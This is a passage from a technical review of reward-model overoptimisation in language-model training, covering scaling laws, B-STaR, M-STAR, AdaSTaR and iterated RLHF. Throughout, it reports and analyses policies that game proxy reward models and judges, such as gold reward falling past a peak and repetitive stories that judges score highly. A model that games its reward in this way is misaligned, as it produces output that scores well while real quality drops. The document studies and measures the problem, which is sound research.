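reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast that improvement shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at very small d, where it gives an infinite slope.

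Setting the slope to zero gives the point where further optimisation starts to reduce quality. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance.

Larger proxy reward models did better. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small reduction in β can have a large effect. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

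These laws describe averages over many questions, and results for individual questions are much noisier. One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) and the gold model scored much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

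The best-of-N law also applies to a simple form of self-training in which each round trains the policy on the top-scoring answer out of 32, assuming the new policy reproduces the selected distribution exactly. In the second round, each of the 32 candidates is already the best of 32, so the winner is the best of 1,024. After three rounds, it is the best of 32,768. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the law gives the gold reward after each round. The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 for both reward models, and shows gold reward in standard deviations.

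| Round | Equivalent N | d | Gain with weaker reward model (β = 0.25) | Gain with stronger reward model (β = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 3.07 | 0.72 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 3.59 | 0.37 | 1.98 |

With the weaker reward model, quality peaks at about 148 samples, between the first and second rounds, and then falls. With the stronger one, quality rises by 1.27 in the first round and then by roughly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the next three, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. That curve also peaks, at d = 4, beyond which quality would fall. The fourth round is an extrapolation well outside the range Gao and colleagues tested.

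### What later studies changed

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality among answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. In their model, the expected gain in quality is at most

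σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected quality of that answer grows very slowly with M. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the initial policy cannot raise the limit. With p = 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

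Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, peak gold reward rose in line with √(log M) (R² = 0.992). A fit to log M was almost as good (R² = 0.990), so the exact form is uncertain. The theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to another. The experiments selected or reweighted existing samples without training a policy, so they don't establish how well the law describes self-training.

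Policies can also game generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared two stories at a time. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge gave gold ratings on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a score. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering, the gold rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460.

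A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to its value in training. Raychev and colleagues compared successive versions of the reasoning judge and found that one that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better policy than a later one that agreed on 82.3%. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on the test pairs than judges that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once led to higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

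The two scaling studies differ on whether larger policies exploit a reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Their result fits the idea that stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses faster, but it does not directly contradict the earlier one, because training steps and KL divergence are different measures.

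In another experiment, Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, using a judge that answered immediately. The peak gold rating rose from 357 under the strongest penalty to 1,122 under the weakest. Over that range, the judge was still good enough for the policy to benefit from moving further from its starting point.

The gold ratings also have limits. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked whether it agreed with people about the policies' stories. It also compares only two stories for the same prompt, so it cannot detect repetition across prompts. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the story from the policy trained with immediate-answer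 judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

### Rewards that fade and rewards that mislead

Whether optimising against a flawed reward lowers quality depends on how the reward's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that too much training against any flawed reward eventually lowers quality, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample. A reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample never lowers quality on average.

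Random errors weaken the reward without reversing it. Gao and colleagues analyse a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings an expected gain in quality of

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

When the variance in answer quality equals the variance in the reward model's error, half of each extra point of reward reflects better quality. If the policy's answers become more alike and the standard deviation of their quality halves, that share drops to 20%, and another halving lowers it to 6%. The reward signal weakens and progress slows towards a plateau, but higher scores still indicate slightly better answers on average.

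A misleading reward favours worse answers, as the reward for length does beyond 300 words. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure, which occurs outside the range of the training data, mostly explains the β term and therefore the fall in gold reward. In the filter example, the reward fades as the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers converge, and it misleads once the filter accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

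Continuing to train on a faded reward mostly wastes computation, while continuing on a misleading one undoes earlier gains. The two can be hard to tell apart in a short run because quality changes little near its peak, so an apparent plateau may come just before a decline. With the weaker reward model in the table, quality stays within about 2% of its maximum from 50 samples to 400. Longer training would reveal the difference, provided that developers evaluate the policy with a trusted measure of quality and not only with the reward model's scores.

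An answer key limits the harm a flawed reward model can do. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the PRM's errors could only affect which correct answers were favoured, which might make the reasoning worse without immediately affecting final-answer accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' additive rule offers less protection because it lets some wrong answers through. Gao and colleagues' curves apply most directly when the reward model is the only source of reward. Even then, a short run, such as the 100 steps in which Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no gaming, may end before the fall.

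## Experiments that keep the reward model fixed and change the sampling

Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by keeping the reward model fixed and changing how the policy samples answers. If the policy then improves further, the old sampling had been limiting training, because the reward model could still pick out better answers than that sampling supplied.

A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the new sampling may have been no better than the old. A positive result can still be misleading if the original settings were poor, and it doesn't rule out that a better reward model would also have helped.

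### How B-STaR chooses its settings

Zeng and colleagues put the idea into practice in B-STaR (Balanced Self-Taught Reasoner), the method that gave their paper its name. It is online RFT with one addition. Before each round, it resets the sampling temperature and the threshold, meaning the score an answer must exceed to enter the training data. The PRM never changes. On mathematics, a round goes as follows:

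1. The policy answers 600 training questions at each temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, and the answer key and PRM score the answers.
2. For each temperature and each threshold from −1 to 1, a program works out which answers would pass and gives every question a balance score. The combination with the highest average score wins.
3. The policy generates 64 answers to each of the 11,500 training questions at the winning temperature.
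4. About 67,500 answers that exceed the winning threshold become the training data.
5. The policy trains on them for 500 steps, starting from the last checkpoint and keeping the optimiser's state.

Let n be the number of answers kept for a question, n′ the number of distinct correct ones among them, and n\* a target number. The balance score is

min(n′/n\*, 1) · n′/n.

The first factor rewards having enough correct answers, and the second penalises accepting wrong ones. The target is the training set size divided by the number of questions, rounded up, which is 6 here.

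In the earlier question about |x|, the policy repeats itself at a low temperature, so perhaps only four distinct answers pass, all of them correct. The score is 4/6 · 4/4 = 0.67. At a medium temperature, six correct and two wrong answers pass, for a score of 1 · 6/8 = 0.75. At a high temperature, six correct and six wrong answers pass, for a score of 1 · 6/12 = 0.5. Based on this question alone, B-STaR would choose the medium temperature.

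In the main mathematics run, B-STaR chose temperatures of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the first four rounds. After that it chose 1.1 in every round but one, when it chose 0.9. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in all the others. Zeng and colleagues explain that the temperature rises because a weak policy needs low temperatures to get answers right, while a stronger one needs higher temperatures to keep its answers varied.

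The average balance score, which B-STaR maximises, also levelled off. It rose from 0.470 to 0.679 over the nine rounds, but the increases shrank from 0.068 after the first round to 0.001 at the end. A finer search, with temperature steps of 0.05, ended only slightly higher, at 0.684. The temperatures it chose fluctuated between 0.85 and 1.15 from the third round on, which suggests that many settings in that range are about equally good.

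### The ablation on GSM8K and MATH

Zeng and colleagues then adjusted one setting at a time, holding the other at its default. The table also includes a run that used B-STaR's late settings from the start. All figures are per cent accuracy for Mistral-7B with the same PRM.

| Temperature | Threshold | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 1.0 | fixed at 0 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| adjusted | fixed at 0 | 53.1 | 25.0 |
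| fixed at 1.0 | adjusted | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| adjusted | adjusted | 53.8 | 27.8 |
| fixed at 1.1 | fixed at −0.1 | 40.4 | 18.2 |

A score near 25% on 500 MATH problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and a score near 50% on the 1,319 GSM8K problems has one of about 1.4. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points on MATH and 1.9 on GSM8K. Testing both models on the same problems reduces these errors somewhat, but the estimates don't include variation between training runs.

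By this standard, the 6.3-point gain from adjusting the temperature on GSM8K is unlikely to be chance, since it is more than three standard errors. On MATH, adjusting the temperature gained nine problems and adjusting the threshold gained seven, and either could be chance. Adjusting both gained 23 problems, about 1.7 standard errors. The appendix lists the full method's GSM8K score as 53.1, the same as with temperature alone, so the threshold may have added nothing there.

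Coverage improved along with accuracy, as the exploration view predicts. With the same PRM, B-STaR reached a Pass@32 of 67.2% on MATH and 93.6% on GSM8K, compared with 62.6% and 91.4% for online RFT.

But B-STaR's temperatures averaged 0.94 over the nine rounds, slightly below the baseline's 1.0, so it did not sample more randomly overall. In the first three rounds it explored less than the baseline. The timing of exploration seems to matter more than the amount. The run that used the late settings throughout ended only a little above ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which scored 36.6% on GSM8K and 17.0% on MATH. B-STaR used those same settings in four of its last five rounds without harm, so they must have done the damage in the early rounds.

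A poorly chosen baseline could still explain the gains. To check, Zeng and colleagues tried 20 other fixed combinations of temperature and threshold, and none did as well as B-STaR. Beating all 20 is better evidence than beating a single baseline, because the best of 20 runs benefits from luck.

B-STaR's advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B. It beat online RFT by 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH, and the best of the other methods by 1.4 and 1.0. Each of these gains is within sampling error.

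### What the threshold changes

Under the published rule, lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 mainly tests the effect of admitting more wrong answers, rather than how strictly to apply the PRM. The rule adds 1 to the PRM score, which lies between −1 and 1, when the final answer is correct, so a threshold of 0 removes hardly any correct answers. Lowering it to −0.1 adds almost nothing except wrong answers with PRM scores between −0.1 and 0.

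This makes B-STaR's choices puzzling. Extra wrong answers increase n but not n′, so they can only lower a question's balance score. A search under the published rule should therefore hardly ever select −0.1 over 0.

A step in the code that Zeng and colleagues released may explain it. The script that compares temperatures ranks the answers to each question and keeps the highest-ranked ones that pass the threshold, up to a limit that is the same for every question. The limit starts at one and rises until the selection is large enough. With a lower threshold, hard questions contribute more wrong answers, so the selection reaches the required size at a lower limit. Suppose another question has six correct answers ranked above two wrong ones. It scores 0.75 with a limit of eight and 1 with a limit of six. Gains of this kind could outweigh the losses on hard questions.

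The script differs from the paper in other ways. It divides the PRM's lowest step score by five before adding it, which may be why the scores lie between −1 and 1. It sets n\* to 8 and adds the dataset's worked solution to each question's candidates with a score of 1. If the training data also included those solutions, hard questions would have had a correct answer even when the policy generated none.

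Whichever version applies, nearly every correct answer passes a threshold of −0.1. The threshold-only run therefore tests how many wrong answers to accept when there are too few correct ones, and how to divide the training data between easy and hard questions. It provides little evidence about whether the PRM can tell good reasoning from bad.

The rule also suggests another possible reason the late settings failed. At the start, the policy gets most MATH problems wrong, so a higher temperature and a lower threshold both let more wrong answers into the training data. A run at temperature 1.1 with all wrong answers removed would show whether early randomness is itself harmful.

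### M-STAR's automatic temperature

Liu and colleagues adjust only the temperature in M-STAR, their final recipe for multimodal models. Every two rounds, they test temperatures from 0.3 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1 and pick the one with the highest Reward-Pass@2 on the validation questions. The PRM ranks correct answers the same way as in the runs with a fixed temperature of 1.0. The table shows MathVista accuracy in per cent.

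| Model | Parameters | Fixed temperature | Automatic temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 8 billion | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4 billion | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| InternVL2 | 2 billion | 48.8 | 50.3 |

The test has 1,000 questions, so the gains amount to 3, 13 and 15 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. All three differences are positive, but none is distinguishable from chance.

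The results by question type are no more consistent. InternVL2 improved on word problems from 52.1% to 65.0%, which more than accounts for its overall gain. On the same problems, MiniCPM-V-2.5 fell from 68.3% to 65.6% and Phi-3.5-Vision from 60.8% to 57.5%.

The selection is also noisy. With 250 validation questions, a Reward-Pass@2 of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the highest of 14 such scores will be partly due to luck. M-STAR may often have missed the best temperature, so the small gains do not show that a better schedule would fail.

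For MiniCPM-V-2.5, coverage measured by Pass@K fell throughout training when the temperature was fixed. With the automatic temperature, it no longer fell steadily at any of the seven temperatures that Liu and colleagues checked, and Reward-Pass@2 was generally higher. Yet accuracy on MathVista rose by only 0.3 points. If lost coverage had been the main constraint on this model, preserving coverage should have helped more. The comparison is imperfect because coverage was measured on questions similar to the training data, while MathVista is a different benchmark.

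### Temperature also changes what the reward model must judge

Both methods keep the reward model fixed but change the answers it has to score. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, it picks the first 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 78% of the time at 1.1. Over a long answer, the higher temperature produces many more unlikely tokens. Some lead to new solutions, and others lead to mistakes that were rare in the PRM's training data.

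B-STaR trained its PRM on answers from the initial policy. By the fifth round the policy had changed, and B-STaR then raised the temperature, which could have moved the answers even further from the PRM's training data. At low temperatures the answers are closer to that data but also more alike, so the PRM has to detect smaller differences. A temperature might therefore work well because the policy explores usefully or because the PRM scores those answers accurately.

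The measures used to choose the temperature cannot separate exploration from exploitation. The balance score rises if the policy finds more correct answers, but also if the PRM filters out more wrong ones. Reward-Pass@2 also combines the two, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Calculating the PRM's AUC at each temperature would be a more direct check. If the AUC stayed level while training improved, exploration would be the better explanation.

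Temperature also affects the training step. A policy that trains on its own samples at temperature 0.5, without any selection, goes from making a choice 80% of the time to making it 94% of the time. B-STaR's first round therefore makes the policy more decisive and gives it cleaner answers, and an ablation on temperature measures both effects together.

### Temperature with an answer key alone

Runs without a learned reward model avoid part of this confusion. On the programming problems in APPS, unit tests were the only reward, so B-STaR adjusted only the temperature. None of the answers kept were wrong, so the second factor of the balance score was always 1 and the score counted only distinct correct programs, up to the target. Zeng and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 17.3% under online RFT to 19.6%, and Pass@32 from 45.8% to 49.3%. On the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge,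 accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.0%.

A PRM cannot explain these gains, but a poor baseline could. The fixed-temperature runs used 0.4, the lowest temperature in B-STaR's range for these tasks. A constant temperature of 0.7 might have performed as well as B-STaR, but the search over fixed settings covered only mathematics.

In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) also ran B-STaR with an answer key in place of its PRM, using Llama-3.2-3B and five samples per question. B-STaR scored 67.8% on ARC-Challenge and 68.4% on CommonsenseQA, while a similar five-sample loop without the automatic adjustment scored 71.4% and 73.0%. A better temperature can reveal few new solutions in only five samples, and Koh and colleagues caution that B-STaR might do much better with its PRM. The result still suggests that the benefit of the adjustment depends on drawing many samples, on the PRM, or on both.

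### Choosing which questions to sample

Developers can also widen sampling by changing which questions the policy attempts. Koh and colleagues found that the ordinary self-training loop trains on questions unevenly. Over ten rounds on ARC-Challenge, it trained on some hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 91.2% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

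For each question, AdaSTaR records the round in which the policy last attempted it and the share of attempts in that round that were correct. The next round starts with the questions that have gone longest without an attempt, taking the hardest of those first. The answer key is the same as before.

A second rule holds back the hard questions while the policy is weak. If the policy attempts m questions in a round with accuracy α, AdaSTaR updates the records of only the first mα² questions in the queue, rounded down. The others keep their old records, so they soon come up again. These tend to be easier, since the hardest questions come first in the queue. With 400 questions, AdaSTaR updates 100 records at 50% accuracy and 324 at 90%.

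The table compares AdaSTaR with the same loop using randomly chosen questions and with a version without the second rule. The GSM8K runs used Qwen2.5-3B, and the others used Llama-3.2-3B. Figures are percentage accuracy at each run's best checkpoint.

| Dataset | Random questions | AdaSTaR | AdaSTaR without the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 73.2 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
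| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 94.2 | 95.6 | 52.4 |
| ANLI (logical inference) | 64.8 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 71.5 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

AdaSTaR never scored lower than choosing questions at random, and its average gain was 1.9 points. The scores are consistent with test sets of 500 questions, or 200 for SVAMP. With sets that small, no single gain is clearly larger than sampling error, and the average gain is about one and a half standard errors. AdaSTaR reached its best score with 58.6% less computation, on average, than the most accurate competing method. Choosing questions better seems to have made accuracy level off sooner, more than it raised the level reached.

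Koh and colleagues describe a sharp decline in average accuracy without the second rule, from 75.9% with random questions to 68.3%. Almost all of the decline comes from CLadder, where nearly every self-training method scored either about 53% or at least 80%, perhaps because some runs found a working approach and others did not. On the other five datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points.

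Favouring hard questions also made the reward less reliable. GPT-4o judged samples of the correct answers on four datasets, and those from the version without the second rule had flawed reasoning 9% more often on average. Ye and colleagues' formula for unsound reward predicts this. Suppose invalid reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time. If the policy reasons validly on half its attempts, about 5% of its correct answers are unsound. If it reasons validly on only 5% of attempts, 49% are unsound. The same answer key therefore gives a less reliable reward on hard questions, where exploration matters most.

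Choosing questions cannot help if the initial policy is too weak. None of the self-training methods improved Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, so the GSM8K runs used a different model.

### Rewarding groups of answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key rewards each correct answer separately. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead uses Pass@K as the training reward, so a group of K answers succeeds if at least one is correct. The check on each answer stays the same, but additional correct answers in a group earn no extra reward. The paper reports that this makes the policy explore more varied answers, which improves its ordinary performance.

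The change shifts effort towards hard questions. If p is the chance that one answer is correct, a small increase in p raises Pass@K by K(1 − p)^(K−1) times that increase. For K = 4, that factor is 2.9 when p is 10% and 0.004 when p is 90%.

*Pass@k Training* attributes much of the benefit to how the total size of the updates varies with p, the policy's success rate on a question, and especially to where it peaks. Under GRPO, the total weight on a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is highest at 50%. Rewarding groups of four answers, with the same normalisation, moves the peak to about 25%. A question that the policy gets right seven times in eight then receives about 8% of the maximum weight, compared with 66% under ordinary GRPO. Such questions took up most of the training weight by the end of Chen and colleagues' long run, in which coverage fell.

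The new objective therefore reduces one cause of lost exploration, which is continued training on questions the policy already answers correctly almost every time. It does not directly help with questions for which every sample is wrong.

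## Experiments that replace, enlarge or update the reward model

The converse experiment keeps the sampling settings fixed and changes the reward model. If the policy then improves further, the old reward model was limiting training, because better scoring of the same kind of samples produced the gain. If nothing improves, the new reward model may be no better than the old one, or the samples may differ too little in quality for better scoring to help.

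A new reward also changes what the policy explores after the first round, because its next answers depend on which earlier ones it trained on. In Zeng and colleagues' online MATH run, adding a process reward model restored the coverage lost by training on the answer key alone. New reward models usually come with new labels, so a gain may reflect extra information about which answers are good rather than better use of the old information.

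### True answers instead of votes

An answer key is the best possible replacement for a reward model used to decide whether answers are correct. Liu and colleagues used one for the extra questions whose answers had come from PRM-weighted votes. In the main comparison, the PRM selected the two responses it scored highest among those that agreed with either the vote or the true answer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The in-domain test consists of 750 questions from the same source as the training data.

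| Extra questions added | Source of their answers | PRM picks top two | In-domain test | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | no | 43.1 | 57.2 |
| none | – | yes | 45.3 | 59.2 |
| from the start | true answers | no | 42.5 | 58.2 |
| from the start | true answers | yes | 42.9 | 59.1 |
| from the start | votes | yes | 43.3 | 58.2 |
| after 25% of training | votes | yes | 42.4 | 57.6 |
| after 50% of training | votes | yes | 42.9 | 58.2 |
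| after 75% of training | votes | yes | 45.0 | 58.8 |

Replacing the votes with true answers lowered the score on the in-domain test by three questions and raised it on MathVista by nine. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points on the in-domain test and 2.2 on MathVista, so neither change is distinguishable from chance. Yet many of the votes were probably wrong, since the policy got fewer than half of the in-domain test questions right in every run.

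Liu and colleagues conclude that adding such questions "helps only when having perfect reward signals". But even with true answers, the extra questions raised only one of four scores (MathVista without the PRM) and lowered the other three. Liu and colleagues also suggest that new questions may make the policy forget what it learned from the old ones. This explanation fits the in-domain results better.

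When the labels came from votes, every extra question supplied training data, because at least one sampled response always agrees with the vote. With true answers, a question supplied data only if the policy had solved it at least once. True answers may therefore have given cleaner labels but fewer hard questions, which could have hidden their benefit. If so, a perfect judge didn't help more because the policy explored too little to solve those questions.

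The experiment replaced only the PRM's judgement of which answers were correct. The PRM still ranked the correct responses, the task where it had helped most, and a more accurate ranking might have produced a further gain.

### A more accurate judge of the same samples

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared five versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They trained four for 100 steps with identical settings except for the reward, and left the fifth untrained. Two of the rewards came from the frozen judges described earlier. One judge produces calibrated probabilities, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The other takes its scores from the model's next-word probabilities. A third reward was random and served as a control, because some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information.

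| Reward | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems (%) | Pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 85.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 89.2 |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.8 to 1.5 points. A perfect judge of final answers would therefore have added little over these 100 steps. The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary one is also uncertain, with an interval of −0.5 to 3.1 points. There was only one run per reward, and evaluating one checkpoint twice gave scores almost a point apart. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the calibrated judge.

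Better ranking could not help in the 57% of groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong. In the all-wrong groups, a judge that scores partial progress could still provide a training signal.

To test this, Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 training problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight. It had failed 823 of them all eight times. For an attempt with n steps, they asked the judge for the probability q(k) that the first error is in step k, and defined progress as

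q(no error) + Σ q(k) · (k − 1)/n.

If the judge is certain that the first error in a six-step attempt is in step 4, progress is 3/6. A wrong answer received a reward of half its progress, here 0.25, and an answer that matched the answer key received 1.

The judge could locate real errors. When the policy restarted 800 failed attempts from just before the step the judge had flagged, it reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted from just after that step. For a randomly chosen step, the two rates were about equal.

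Even so, the partial credit had no clear benefit. After 50 steps on the hard problems, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems was 75.7% with partial credit and 75.3% with the key alone, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 2.1 points. Without partial credit, 42 to 51% of the groups in that run would have given the policy no signal. Partial credit can reward sound early steps, but it does not supply the next one. A reward can thus restore a signal where exploration has failed without producing many more correct answers, at least in a short run.

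A third run on the hard problems used only the judge and reached 74.1%. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap about a third as large as the key's. The run used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the smaller gap also made the updates smaller. Razin and colleagues' theory of reward variance predicts slower progress in this situation, and accuracy on the training problems was still rising at the end. Part of the shortfall may therefore be due to slow training rather than a lower maximum accuracy.

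### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what happens when developers train a new reward model in every round. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Here, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large gold reward model made these choices instead of people.

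The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each of the four rounds had three stages:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
2. A new reward model, starting from the same initial weights each time, trained on these comparisons.
3. The policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

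Wolf and colleagues measured the gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps, and ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

In the most informative version, each round of PPO started from the policy's initial fine-tuned weights. Because the first and fourth rounds differed only in the reward model, any improvement had to come from it. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round.

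Newer comparisons helped even when their number stayed the same. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which was also trained on 1,000. The later comparisons covered answers from a policy that had already trained against a reward model, and those answers are similar to what the next policy will produce. This is direct evidence that distribution shift had been limiting training.

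Keeping all the data, which amounts to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, gave the highest gold reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. When the number of comparisons was fixed, drawing them from all the rounds was only slightly better than using the latest ones.

The gains faded after about three rounds. The policy started afresh each round, so losses of diversity could not have accumulated across rounds. Returns can therefore diminish even when the policy has not stopped exploring. Two likely causes are that the later reward models had fewer errors left to correct and that each batch of 1,000 comparisons enlarged the dataset by a smaller proportion (100%, then 50%, then 33%). The policy's capacity and the fixed number of PPO steps may also have limited the gains in every round.

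The fading also resembles convergence to what Wolf and colleagues call a performatively stable reward model. Retraining would not change such a model, because it is still the best fit to the answers a policy produces after training against it. A general theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks this condition, so repeated retraining might never converge.

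Wolf and colleagues found that some gaming of the reward model remained after four rounds, whichever method they used. To detect it, they put the reward model's scores and the gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. The mismatch shrank at first, as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data, then grew again as the policy moved beyond them. Average scores had hidden part of this mismatch.

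The experiment was likely to find a reward-model bottleneck because its first-round reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, about half the number that Gao and colleagues' models needed to do clearly better than chance. Both sizes of reward model were also smaller than the policy. The results show how much a weak reward model can hurt performance, but a developer who already has a strong one should expect a smaller gain from retraining it.

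### Enlarging the reward model

The 160-million-parameter reward models consistently led to higher gold rewards than the 70-million-parameter ones, in line with the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues. The benefit of size depended on how Wolf and colleagues used the models. They tried combining the reward models from all rounds so far by taking either the average or the lowest of their scores. Averaging the smaller models' scores did no better than using the latest model alone, but both methods came close to the results of keeping all the data when the models were larger.

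Using the lowest score as the reward is cautious, because an answer needs a high score from every model to do well. This works only if each model scores good answers fairly reliably, since a single mistaken low score gives a good answer a low reward. That may be why larger models helped this method so much.

### Policies that a new reward model did not rescue

Online RFT and B-STaR do not return the policy to its initial weights, which would discard what it has learned. Wolf and colleagues therefore also tested policies that continued from the end of the previous round. These policies exploited the reward model in each of the first two rounds. Their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although each round used a new reward model trained on their latest answers. Policies that restarted from the initial weights, with the same method of combining comparisons,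 improved in every round.

Wolf and colleagues got better results from a compromise, in which each round started from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. On average, these policies improved steadily and benefited from the larger reward model, but they did not catch up with the policies that started afresh. Runs that had exploited the reward model most severely never recovered.

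Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the continued policies to lost entropy. If so, both bottlenecks limited training, because a better reward model can't help a policy that no longer produces varied answers. Low entropy can also weaken the reward model, because nearly identical answers differ little in quality and a reward model learns little from comparing them. The continued policies may therefore have had worse reward models as well as less variety.

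This interpretation is complicated by the fact that the policies lost entropy while learning to exploit a flawed reward model, so they entered the next round with learned exploits as well as low entropy. A policy that had lost as much entropy by training on an answer key might have recovered more easily. Stopping each round before the gold reward falls, then continuing with a new reward model, would help separate the two causes. If the policy still stalled, lost exploration would be the more likely explanation.

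The methods also penalized drift from different starting points. Policies that started afresh were always penalized for moving away from the initial policy. The averaged policies had a new starting point in each round, so they could drift further from the initial policy and from the answers used to train the early reward models.

### Updating the reward model during training

Developers can also update the reward model while the policy trains. Singhal and colleagues did this in D2PO, the study in which fixed reward models fell to about 50% accuracy. They first trained a reward model on 1,600 labelled comparisons. During training, they collected another 1,000 to 4,000 gold labels in stages, usually for the pairs of new answers that the reward model separated least clearly. After each update, the reward model labelled more pairs to train the policy, 16,000 to 64,000 in total.

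For comparison, a fixed reward model was trained on the same total number of gold labels, all for answers collected before policy training began. It led to much lower gold rewards on the artificial tasks, and they remained lower even when it was trained on 50,000 labels. Labels on the policy's current answers were therefore far more useful than labels on its original ones.

The new gold labels also trained the policy directly, which would help even if the reward model never changed. One comparison partly controls for this by training the policy on the same gold labels without a reward model. In Word Collector, that policy needed 300 new labels to reach the level D2PO reached with 100. D2PO also did better on two of the other three tasks but had no clear advantage on the third, arithmetic. The extra labels produced by the reward model were therefore often useful. Isolating the effect of updating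 the reward model would require another run that trains the policy on the new gold labels but keeps the reward model fixed.

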